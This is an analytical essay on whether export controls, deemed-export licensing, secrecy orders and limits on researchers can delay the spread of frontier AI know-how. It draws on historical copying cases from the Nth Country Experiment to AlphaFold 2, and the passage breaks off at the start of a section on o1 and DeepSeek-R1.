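# Can controls on people and research stop the spread of frontier AI know-how?

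## What know-how is, and which rules try to hold it back

Know-how for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, is everything a developer needs besides chips, electric power and money: training methods, computer code, recipes for choosing and preparing data, and the practical skill of the staff. Governments have tried for decades to keep comparable knowledge about weapons, aircraft and semiconductors from rival states. They require licenses to share some of it with foreign employees, refuse visas, order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and screen the foreign ties of university researchers. The United States and China have recently applied some of these controls to AI. How well a control can work depends a good deal on the form the know-how takes, because a paper, a trick of the trade and a computer file leave a laboratory in different ways.

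### Four forms of know-how

People publish methods deliberately, in papers, conference talks, patents and code posted online. Copying these methods takes a download and the time of people who can follow the text.

Developers keep other methods unpublished, including algorithmic secrets, which let them get more capability from the same computing power. They also hold the source code for training and notes on which data to use and in what mixture. All of this is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and hand over. It can leave in a copied file or a conversation between former colleagues, and every employee who changes jobs takes some of it along. Copying it takes almost no effort, but using the copy takes more work because code written around one company's machines rarely runs on another's without changes.

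Tacit knowledge is practical skill that nobody has written down, such as an engineer's sense of whether a faltering training run will recover. People acquire it by doing the work or by working beside someone who can already do it. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report, distinguished it from scientific theory, news of who is making progress on what, and knowledge built into equipment. The panel wrote that scientific papers generally do not capture tacit knowledge and that it passes through something like an apprenticeship, which is why long research visits were a leading concern of US intelligence agencies. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, likewise justifies its licensing of foreign staff on the ground that no method of disclosing design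 know-how is more effective than working side by side. Copying tacit skill takes months or years, and the usual way to get it faster is to hire someone who has it.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in files that can be stolen, carelessly transferred or deliberately released, and copying them takes only storage and bandwidth. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. As Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out, they can also remove its restrictions, modify it or study it to build a competitor. But the weights don't contain the code, data or judgement that produced them, so someone who steals them gets a finished model and only some clues about how to make the next one.

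### The instruments

Most American controls start from a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number, and whether an export needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the user and the intended use. The State Department keeps a separate list for arms and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Bureau's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations, covers nearly every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere, with stated exclusions. But covered items that match no entry on the Commerce Control List fall into a residual class, EAR99, and usually need no licence.

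The deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. It applies, for example, when an engineer explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague at the next desk, a case that controls on shipments abroad would do little to prevent. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum.

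Secrecy orders restrict what inventors can disclose. When the head of an interested agency judges that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold both the patent and publication of the application. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes three types of order. One mainly prevents unlawful exports and otherwise allows wide use of the data, another treats the contents as classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An order lasts a year, and agencies can renew it annually. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's compilation of the office's figures, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 fell into the category for private inventors. Secrecy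 orders attach to patent applications, so they don't cover an AI training method that a company keeps as a trade secret instead of trying to patent it.

Research security means measures at universities and funding bodies to prevent unwanted transfer: rules on disclosing foreign ties, vetting, and restrictions on partners. Some of these measures are imposed through the terms of a grant. The Corson panel proposed an early, mild version for a small class of sensitive projects. Under this proposal, the government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part. It could also see manuscripts on submission and have 60 days to request changes, but could not require them. Visa controls act earlier. A government can refuse entry to a foreign scientist, or admit them on condition that they keep to an agreed field or itinerary.

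All of these rules restrict what foreigners may learn, while exit controls restrict a country's own experts. Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop people from leaving if they are suspected of breaking export or technology-trade law in ways that could put the country's industry or technology at risk, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews. Beijing had reportedly already kept senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, for fear that Western companies would poach them. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also says the rules allow exit bans on Chinese citizens.

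### One hire, step by step

Suppose an AI laboratory in California wants to hire a researcher who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa to test what an unreleased model can do. Some of the tests will check whether the model can explain how to make advanced chips.

The laboratory has to think about export control before the researcher arrives. JD Supra's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* explains that an employer sponsoring a foreign worker for certain visas, including the common H-1B, must tell the immigration service whether the job will require an export licence. To answer, the laboratory has to classify the information the researcher will see by checking it against the control list. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Much of the laboratory's information will match nothing on the list or will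 already be public. That may not be true of the chip tests. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how the deemed export rule applies to AI companies, argues that an evaluation before release can disclose controlled information to the person running it, because the model may produce that information on request.

The next step is to determine the person's nationality, which the Bureau bases on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who has since gained permanent residency in Britain therefore counts as British. In doubtful cases the Bureau looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. A licence is necessary only if sending the same technology to the person's country would require one, and even then exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, who form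 the largest group of elite AI researchers trained abroad, so this laboratory must apply for a licence.

Each application covers one person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) call for a passport, visa and work permit, a letter of explanation, a résumé and a plan for protecting the technology. The letter must state where the release will happen, in what form, what the researcher will do with the information and what the employer hopes to gain. "For research purposes" is too vague an answer. The résumé must cover education, every job, publications and military service, and the applicant must explain any gap, because officials use it to judge the risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. The form also requires a dollar value for the export, and the guidelines allow a nominal $1.

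While officials consider the application, the laboratory must keep the researcher away from the controlled work, but the researcher can do other work, which may be most of the job in an AI laboratory. The Bureau's stated policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the conditions. The researcher then certifies in writing not to pass the technology on without authorisation, and the employer reports every year on the researcher's visa and employment. The reports stop when the researcher gets a green card, which makes the licence unnecessary, or leaves the company. When the researcher leaves, the employer notes where he or she has gone, if it knows.

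Day-to-day protection of the technology relies on a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled information and under what conditions. The Bureau looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Universities and defence contractors have used such plans for decades, mostly to guard stored files and equipment. An AI laboratory has to adapt the idea, because a model can generate controlled information that was never stored in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff queries to internal models and the models' responses. Vetting would be stricter for staff with more access: a check of immigration status and sanctions lists for most employees, a review of foreign contacts for those who query unreleased models, and something closer to a government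 clearance for the few who could move raw weights.

Licensing does not solve every case. If the tests involved weapons data under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny applications for Chinese nationals, so the laboratory would probably have to keep the researcher off those evaluations. State law also makes screening harder. A California employer that commissions an outside background report must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the candidate request a copy, which suits an ordinary credit or reference check much better than a counterintelligence check.

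### Why published work is free

These controls generally don't apply to knowledge that is already public. The Commerce regulations do not cover unclassified technology and software once someone has made them available to the public without restricting their further spread, and posting them on an open website is enough. A model whose weights anyone may download seems to qualify. However, some encryption software stays under control after publication, as do files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

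The regulations also exempt work on its way to publication. The fundamental research exclusion covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Foreign students and visitors can take part in such research without a licence for its results.

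This policy took shape in the early 1980s, when officials in Washington feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting militarily from open American science. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the Corson study to investigate. Its panel heard secret briefings from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The panel found that losses of American technology were extensive, but that universities and open communication accounted for very little of them. Intelligence officials attributed about 70 per cent of the militarily significant acquisitions to the Soviet and East European intelligence services, which used both open and covert means. The panel found no specific case in which information from an academic source had damaged US security.

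The National Academies panel therefore proposed a demanding test. Government should leave university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions: it was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to application; it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques; its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit; and the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with controls as secure as American ones. Frontier AI would plausibly meet the first two conditions, but the last is much harder to meet now that China has capable developers of its own. The panel generally preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead, to security by secrecy.

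President Reagan turned much of this into policy in 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, or National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to classify it, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Academics welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned of a loophole. The directive bars other restrictions except as provided in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls are based on statutes. The policy has nevertheless lasted. The Pentagon restated it in 2008 and again in a later memorandum by Under Secretary Carter, which the Federation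 of American Scientists described as nearly identical.

The directive matters less to a private AI company than the regulations do, because it concerns federally funded work. Under the regulations, a training method that the company intends to publish is outside export control. If the company keeps the method proprietary, the regulations can apply, but a licence is required only if the control list covers the method. Export control can therefore reinforce a company's secrecy, but the government can't use it to stop a company from publishing a method. To do that, officials would need to classify the method, create a new exception like the one for gun files, or persuade the company not to publish.

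### What counts as a release

A deemed export happens only when there is a "release". Under the current text, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes on such technology or code in speech or writing. Using passwords or similar access information to cause a release also requires authorisation. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau explained that a brief look at an item or theoretical access to it is not a release unless it reveals the underlying technology.

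The definition of a release used to be broader. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also included the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States, which the current wording no longer lists. A researcher who goes home and explains a controlled process to colleagues still makes a release, because oral exchanges abroad count. But one who just does better work there, using tacit knowledge gained over four years in an American laboratory, probably does not.

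AI fits these categories awkwardly. The rule expressly includes source code and excludes object code, the machine-run version of a program that people can hardly read. Weights are also unreadable numbers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together are the whole working system. Whether such a release needs a licence is a separate question. In May 2025, the Bureau withdrew the rule that would have put certain weights on the control list.

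It is even harder to call a conversation with a model a release, because the user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing weights, architecture or code. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the label a considerable stretch for that reason, although the Commerce Department applied it in June 2026, when it briefly required the developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can extract capability through the chat window by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The essay responds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule exempts object code. That seems right as a reading of the current rule, but it leaves open whether the rule suits a product from which a rival can learn so much by asking questions.

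A second theory is that the individual answer is the controlled item. Instructions for making a missile part are technical data whether an engineer or a model wrote them. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards, and every model produced information that would likely fall under the ITAR in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were correct. The exclusion for published material would not always apply, since a model can combine scattered facts into something no one has published, and it gives the result to one user rather than the public. This theory protects knowledge about missiles and chips but does little to protect knowledge of how to build the model.

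### How to judge a control

The success of a control on know-how depends on whether a rival still gets the know-how and manages to use it, how long the control delays the rival, and what the country imposing it loses. A control can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A rule that stops nobody may still delay a rival by two years, which could matter a great deal in a field where the leader's advantage lasts months. The Corson panel also saw delay as the realistic benefit, because it doubted that controls could protect sensitive information for long against a determined adversary with many channels to choose from.

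The harm these controls do is easy to overlook because it falls on people other than those who make the rules. The panel listed slower scientific advance, weaker training of new researchers, and higher prices and lost market share for high-technology firms. In AI, the greatest risk is probably losing staff. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that as of July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A rule that drives some of them away may hurt the leading country more than it slows a rival, and they may take their skills directly to that rival.

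Evidence on all this is poor, and better record-keeping would only partly improve it. The National Academies panel broke a transfer into four steps: the adversary tries to obtain information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology and grows militarily stronger as a result. Investigators knew most about the early steps, which were the least relevant to the question the panel had to answer. To measure the harm from any one channel, analysts would have to trace many pieces of information from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon. Tracing information this way would be difficult even between two friendly companies willing to give interviews.

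It is harder to tell when a control has worked than when it has failed. A theft may end in a prosecution, but a kept secret leaves no event to record, and its owner often cannot tell whether a rival has quietly found the same thing. Nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the control. A Chinese laboratory months behind an American one may lack a method, or it may lack chips, which the United States also restricts. A laboratory that catches up may have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it or worked it out alone. The Corson panel admitted that its central finding, the absence of proven damage from universities, was open to varying interpretations. The evidence was so incomplete and anecdotal that the finding could mean either that little harm had occurred or that no one had been able to trace it.

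## Theory: what a control on knowledge can delay

When records can't show whether a control worked, people tend to judge it by what they already believe about how knowledge spreads. One theory is that know-how leaks no matter what its owner does, and that copying is easy once a rival knows the thing can be done. The opposing theory is that copying is slow even with all the documents in hand, because much of what matters is the skill of experienced people and the way they work together. If the leakage theory is right, a control on documents can delay a rival, though probably not for long. If copying is slow anyway, most of the delay would exist without any control, and only limits on the movement of people would add much to it.

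### The case for leakage

In the classic account, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow observed that information often costs very little to pass on, so anyone who buys it can reproduce it and end the seller's monopoly. Keeping it inside the firm protects it only partly, because using information productively reveals some of it and staff who change jobs spread it. Arrow expected little from the law, because it is very hard to define one item of information sharply enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Officials drafting a control list for AI training methods would face the same difficulty.

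A follower also avoids the leader's mistakes. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, reject the leakage theory for modern weapons but explain its logic: imitators save the cost of the original research, don't waste years on designs that can't work, and can spend what they save on improvements. Some of this benefit requires no leak. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Similarly, a developer that sees a competitor's model do something new learns that the goal is worth paying for. A control on know-how can't prevent that unless the leader also hides the model.

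In ordinary industry, copying a product is usually cheaper than inventing it, but still costs a large share of what the inventor spent. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent of the time. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, in many cases because the innovator had know-how from long specialised experience that imitators could not easily get. Scherer cites a 1987 survey by Levin and colleagues, which found that in 86 per cent of industries, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of what the first developer had spent on research.

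Mansfield's team also found that patents raised the cost of copying patented products by a median of 11 per cent overall, about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, and about 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. Without patents, rivals could often work out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply, so legal protection added most where the knowledge was easiest to copy. By analogy, a control on AI know-how might do more to protect a compact training trick than the skill of running a huge computing cluster. The analogy is loose because a patent holder can sue an imitator, whereas an American agency can do little to stop a laboratory in Beijing from using a method it has already learned.

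### The case for slow copying

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to state the rule she follows, and a beginner who memorised the rule would still fall off. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he recalled an imported machine for blowing light bulbs at a Hungarian factory that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine worked well in Germany.

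The sociologist Harry Collins, known for a study of laboratories trying to copy a laser, built on this to explain how skill passes between people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans argue that scientists can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. Some of this knowledge is bodily, such as the touch needed to build and adjust equipment. Some is the collective judgement scientists use to decide whose skill and results to trust, which matters most in new research, where experiments conflict and nobody yet knows the right answer. Frontier AI involves little bodily skill, since most of the work happens at a keyboard. It probably involves a good deal of collective judgement, because a team must decide which of many small, conflicting experiments to believe before it commits to an expensive training run. But "only through social interaction"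 seems too strong, because a rival team can also learn by doing the work itself, which takes longer, and a control on people can force it to learn that way.

How fast a follower learns depends on what it already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) coined the title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge. Students who already know the programming language Pascal, for example, learn LISP much more effectively than beginners do. Similarly, firms that do their own research are better at using other people's.

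Absorptive capacity belongs to an organisation as well as to its members. One well-informed employee can bring in an idea from outside, but colleagues need enough background to understand it, and someone has to know who in the firm could use it. This limits what a rival gains by hiring a single expert. If controls cut a rival off from foreign methods, however, it may do more research of its own, and that research will make it better at using whatever leaks later.

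Gilli and Gilli combine these ideas and apply them to weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each part can interfere with others in ways that engineers discover only by testing. Designers settle many of the resulting trade-offs by experience and can't always explain their choices. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what the team knew. The work has also become so specialised that a strong civilian industry no longer helps much with it.

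Gilli and Gilli test this by comparing two attempts at imitation. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and limited access to British know-how, yet it caught up within three to five years. China had far more help in imitating the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and it recruited engineers from Western aerospace organisations and obtained the wreck of an earlier American stealth aircraft. The Chinese J-20 still took about twenty years to enter service, roughly as long as the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judge that it remained inferior in 2018, especially in its engines.

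The comparison supports the view that documents alone are less useful than they seem. It is weaker evidence about controls, because secrecy had failed and the delay came from the difficulty of the work. Two cases can't separate the effect of complexity from everything else that changed in a century, and China started from Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli reply that even the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production a few years after stopping it. Presumably, though, much of that money would go to tooling and suppliers, and relatively little to recovering lost skill.

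### The shortest route

Both theories fit into one simple model. Suppose a leader finds a better training method. A follower can get it through publication, by hiring someone who knows it, by theft, by distillation or by discovering it independently. Each route takes some time to deliver the knowledge and some more time before the follower can make it work. The follower's lag is the total for the fastest route:

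lag = the smallest value of (time to arrive + time to absorb) among the open routes

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Months to arrive | Months to absorb | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hiring | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Theft of code | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Distillation | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Independent discovery | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Publication | 14 | 2 | 16 |

The follower is 7 months behind and catches up by hiring. If the leader's government closes that route completely, the follower uses stolen code instead and the lag rises to 10 months, so a perfect control on hiring adds only 3 months. Stopping theft as well raises the lag to 11 months, the time distillation takes. Stopping distillation too raises it to 14 months, which is the limit because no control on the leader's know-how can prevent independent discovery. A ban on publication adds nothing in this example, because the follower always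 has a faster route than waiting for the paper.

A partial control can work as well as a total one. Delaying every hire by 3 months has the same effect here as banning hiring, and it would probably drive away fewer people.

In practice, routes can depend on each other. A stolen program is easier to use with help from a former employee who wrote part of it, so blocking either route can slow the other. Arrival times are also uncertain, so a usually slow route may sometimes be the fastest, and closing it would help a little on average. Still, the delay from a control depends as much on the next-best route as on how well the control works.

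### What the leader loses

Controls can slow the leader too. Suppose the control on hiring cuts the leader's rate of progress by 10 per cent, another invented number. A useful unit of capability is a month of normal progress, meaning the progress the leader would make in a month without the control.

In the first case, a rival loses 3 months at the start but then advances at the normal rate through its own research. The leader's advantage jumps from 7 months to 10, then shrinks by a tenth of a month every month. The 3-month gain is gone after 30 months, and the rival has caught up after 100. If the leader were slowed by only 2 per cent, the gain would last 150 months.

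A rival that only copies, by contrast, is where the leader was 10 months ago. The slowed leader made 9 months of normal progress in that time, so the gap is (1 − 0.1) × (7 + 3) = 9 months, up from 7. It stays there for as long as the control and the copying continue. The copier can't take advantage of the leader's slower pace because everything it copies comes from the leader. On these numbers, the control would widen the gap unless it slowed the leader by 30 per cent or more.

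If the control affects only methods found after it begins, the follower keeps copying older work at the old speed while the leader has already slowed. The gap between them therefore narrows to 6.3 months in month 7 before widening to 9 months in month 10, so someone who judged the policy after half a year would think it had backfired.

Most rivals copy some methods and invent others. Cohen and Levinthal argue that the ability to absorb new methods quickly comes from doing research, which suggests that a fast copier will rarely only copy. Leading Chinese AI developers are therefore probably closer to the independent rival than to the copier, which makes any harm a control does to the leader more serious.

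*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection for unpublished AI methods. The lowest two consist mostly of ordinary good security and impose little burden. The highest two involve isolated, shielded workrooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The RAND team expects these to change how organisations operate, and treats compartmentalisation, which restricts what each employee knows, as the central principle of defence. But a firm's ability to learn depends on knowledge moving between its employees, and researchers find out what their colleagues know through some of the conversations that security officers would want to stop.

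### Which theory fits AI

The best argument for expecting AI know-how to leak is that many of the secrets are small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in March 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking for government help against spies and had a commercial interest in such secrets, but in the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call algorithmic insights compact and easy to transfer, and note that they can escape in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

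Independent researchers can also discover many of these methods themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers had found about half of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end H100 chips. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies. If so, independent discovery may be much faster than in the invented table.

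The argument that know-how spreads slowly rests on the scale of frontier training. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer needs large experiments to learn which to trust. A very large training run also requires specialists in data, software and hardware to keep thousands of chips working together and to decide quickly whether a bad reading is a passing fault or the start of a failure. No single employee can take that ability with them, so a rival that hired one person might learn a technique but still lack the team to use it.

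But scale also supports the leakage theory. A lab may spend millions of dollars finding out that a promising idea fails in large models, and an employee can then tell a former colleague in one sentence. AI is also easier to copy than fighter aircraft. Copied code is identical to the original, whereas a copied engine part may not be, and engineers can rehearse much of a training run at small scale. Frontier AI is a commercial industry, so its skills circulate among many civilian employers, more like the engineering skills of 1906 than those behind the F-22. I think leakage better describes how individual methods spread, while team skill probably explains more of the delay for newcomers than for established rivals.

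Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Amodei gave a faster rate, with costs falling about fourfold a year. At these rates, a rival 7 months behind in methods would need roughly 1.8 to 2.2 times the leader's compute to match it, and a rival 10 months behind would need about 2.4 to 3.2 times as much. The 3 extra months in the example therefore help the leader, but a rival with enough spare chips could make up for them.

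A good test of the two theories would be to compare how long established rivals take to use a method that a leader has published in full with how long they take to match an unpublished one. Full publication gives everyone the knowledge at once, so any remaining delay is mostly the time needed to absorb it. If rivals use published methods within weeks but take many months to match unpublished ones, access to the knowledge is the main obstacle. Similar delays in both cases would point to tacit skill. Hiring offers another test. A single recruit should be enough to close a gap in methods, but a gap in team skill should close only after a group moves or a rival completes several large runs of its own. Both tests would need rivals with similar computing power.

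### When machines hold the skill

The second theory's main assumption, that tacit skill is hard to steal because it stays in the human expert, may not hold for AI systems that can do research. A model's skill is in its weights, including any skill that no one could write down, so anyone who copies the file gets all of it. Scher calls such systems "trivially copyable" and expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, within several years. Someone who stole one would get the ability to do research along with the product, and could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

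Without stealing anything, a follower might shorten its absorption time on every route by using a capable public model to explain papers, adapt unfamiliar code and diagnose failed training runs. Suppose this halves the absorption times in the table. Hiring then takes 6 months and theft 7, so closing the hiring route delays the follower by 1 month instead of 3. If absorption took no time, stealing code would be the fastest route, at 4 months, and a control on hiring would add no delay.

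Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. Developers are now handing so much research work to their models that this judgement is a weak basis for policy. A better objection is that a general research model may lack a particular laboratory's experience, much of which sits in the laboratory's code, experiment records and internal discussions. A thief would have to steal those files as well as the model, and give the model access to them. Another is that running many copies requires chips, so a rival short of compute would gain less than the ease of copying suggests.

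The most important objection is that skill held in weights may be easier to guard than skill held by people. The RAND study points out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while ideas spread through documents, conversations and people's memories. Employees can take what they know to a competitor, but they can't memorize a large set of weights. If research skill moves from staff to models, restrictions on foreign researchers will probably matter less and the security of a few computer systems much more. A single theft of weights could then harm the leader more than losing any one employee does today.

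## Attempts to rebuild a technology from what was public

AI models with research skill are new, so nearly all the evidence on copying concerns people who worked from what a technology's owner had made public. An American weapons laboratory once tested this deliberately. More often, the copiers wanted the technology for themselves, and someone recorded what information they had.

### A bomb design from the library

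In May 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. "Nth country" was analysts' term for whichever state would get nuclear weapons next. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could achieve using only unclassified technology. It chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their PhDs. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left a year later.

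The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the project's records. The physicists could read open literature and get unclassified computing help, but had to avoid anything secret. They dealt with the supervising committee only in writing, because managers feared that committee members might reveal, even by raising an eyebrow, that the physicists were on the right track. The work took nearly three years, part-time, although the laboratory had planned for one. In April 1967 the physicists put their weapon through a "hypothetical test" on paper. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, later told them that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

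The three had advantages that the wartime designers at Los Alamos lacked. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published work on explosives and nuclear physics. They were also unusually able. The laboratory placed them in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and Frank, when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, suggested not. But two reviewers pointed out that the three had picked the harder of two designs partly because it was more interesting, while a government would care more about quick results. Three years may therefore overstate how long secrecy about the design would delay a state with equally able people.

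But nobody built a bomb from this design. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to getting nuclear weapons. The project estimated that plants to produce it would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year, and would need several hundred staff. A state can work on the design while it builds the plants, so keeping the design secret delays the weapon only if the design takes longer than the plants.

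### A laser nobody could build from articles

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories that tried to build their own working TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

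Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a working one, or by exchanging staff with them. Of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period. Visits often failed too, and the visitors had to go back or phone with more questions.

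People with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that builders who had seen another laboratory's laser made a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Those working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the misleading impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British team found the machining impossible, while another filed its electrodes roughly from templates and an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that co-operation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

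Scientists held things back as well. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something but never lets anyone else do it. The study therefore can't separate skill that nobody could write down from facts that people chose to leave out or had not noticed. The length of a wire, for example, can be given in one sentence once someone knows that it matters. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group trying to follow it still began by telephoning the scientists who wrote it.

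According to Collins's footnotes, a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so experts could work out much of what was kept secret on their own. The footnotes also show that sharing slowed the leader's own work. One of the inventors reported that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year.

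### Early GPT models and AlphaFold 2

AI developers depend less on the details of physical equipment, but they can also miss details that matter. OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. Its paper explained the model's structure and how the company had gathered the training text. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size. They had rebuilt the dataset, adapted another team's public code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, followed the same specification and posted his code, but warned that it had not matched the original's performance and that he couldn't find out why. One British group in Collins's study had the same experience with what looked like an exact copy of a working laser.

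The GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, described the model in detail but included very little about how to keep such a large training run going. Outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's own service. The Israeli company AI21 offered a model of similar size fifteen months after the paper. Meta released another, OPT-175B, in May 2022, along with the logbook of its training. Meta's engineers had used 992 chips for about two months and restarted the run by hand at least 35 times.

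AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a scientific contest in November 2020. At first DeepMind described the method only in outline. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. The team, led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, learned from the contest that a neural network could predict the shapes and roughly how DeepMind's was organised. It worked out the rest from its own experiments and long experience with proteins. It had much less computing power than DeepMind, and its program remained less accurate. DeepMind published its full method and code in July 2021, on the day the academics' paper appeared. Withholding the details had therefore kept the best outside group from approaching AlphaFold 2's accuracy for only about half a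 year.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed strong results in mathematics and programming, some worked examples and its general approach, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. It did not publish a training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted as a wish to stop others from training on it.

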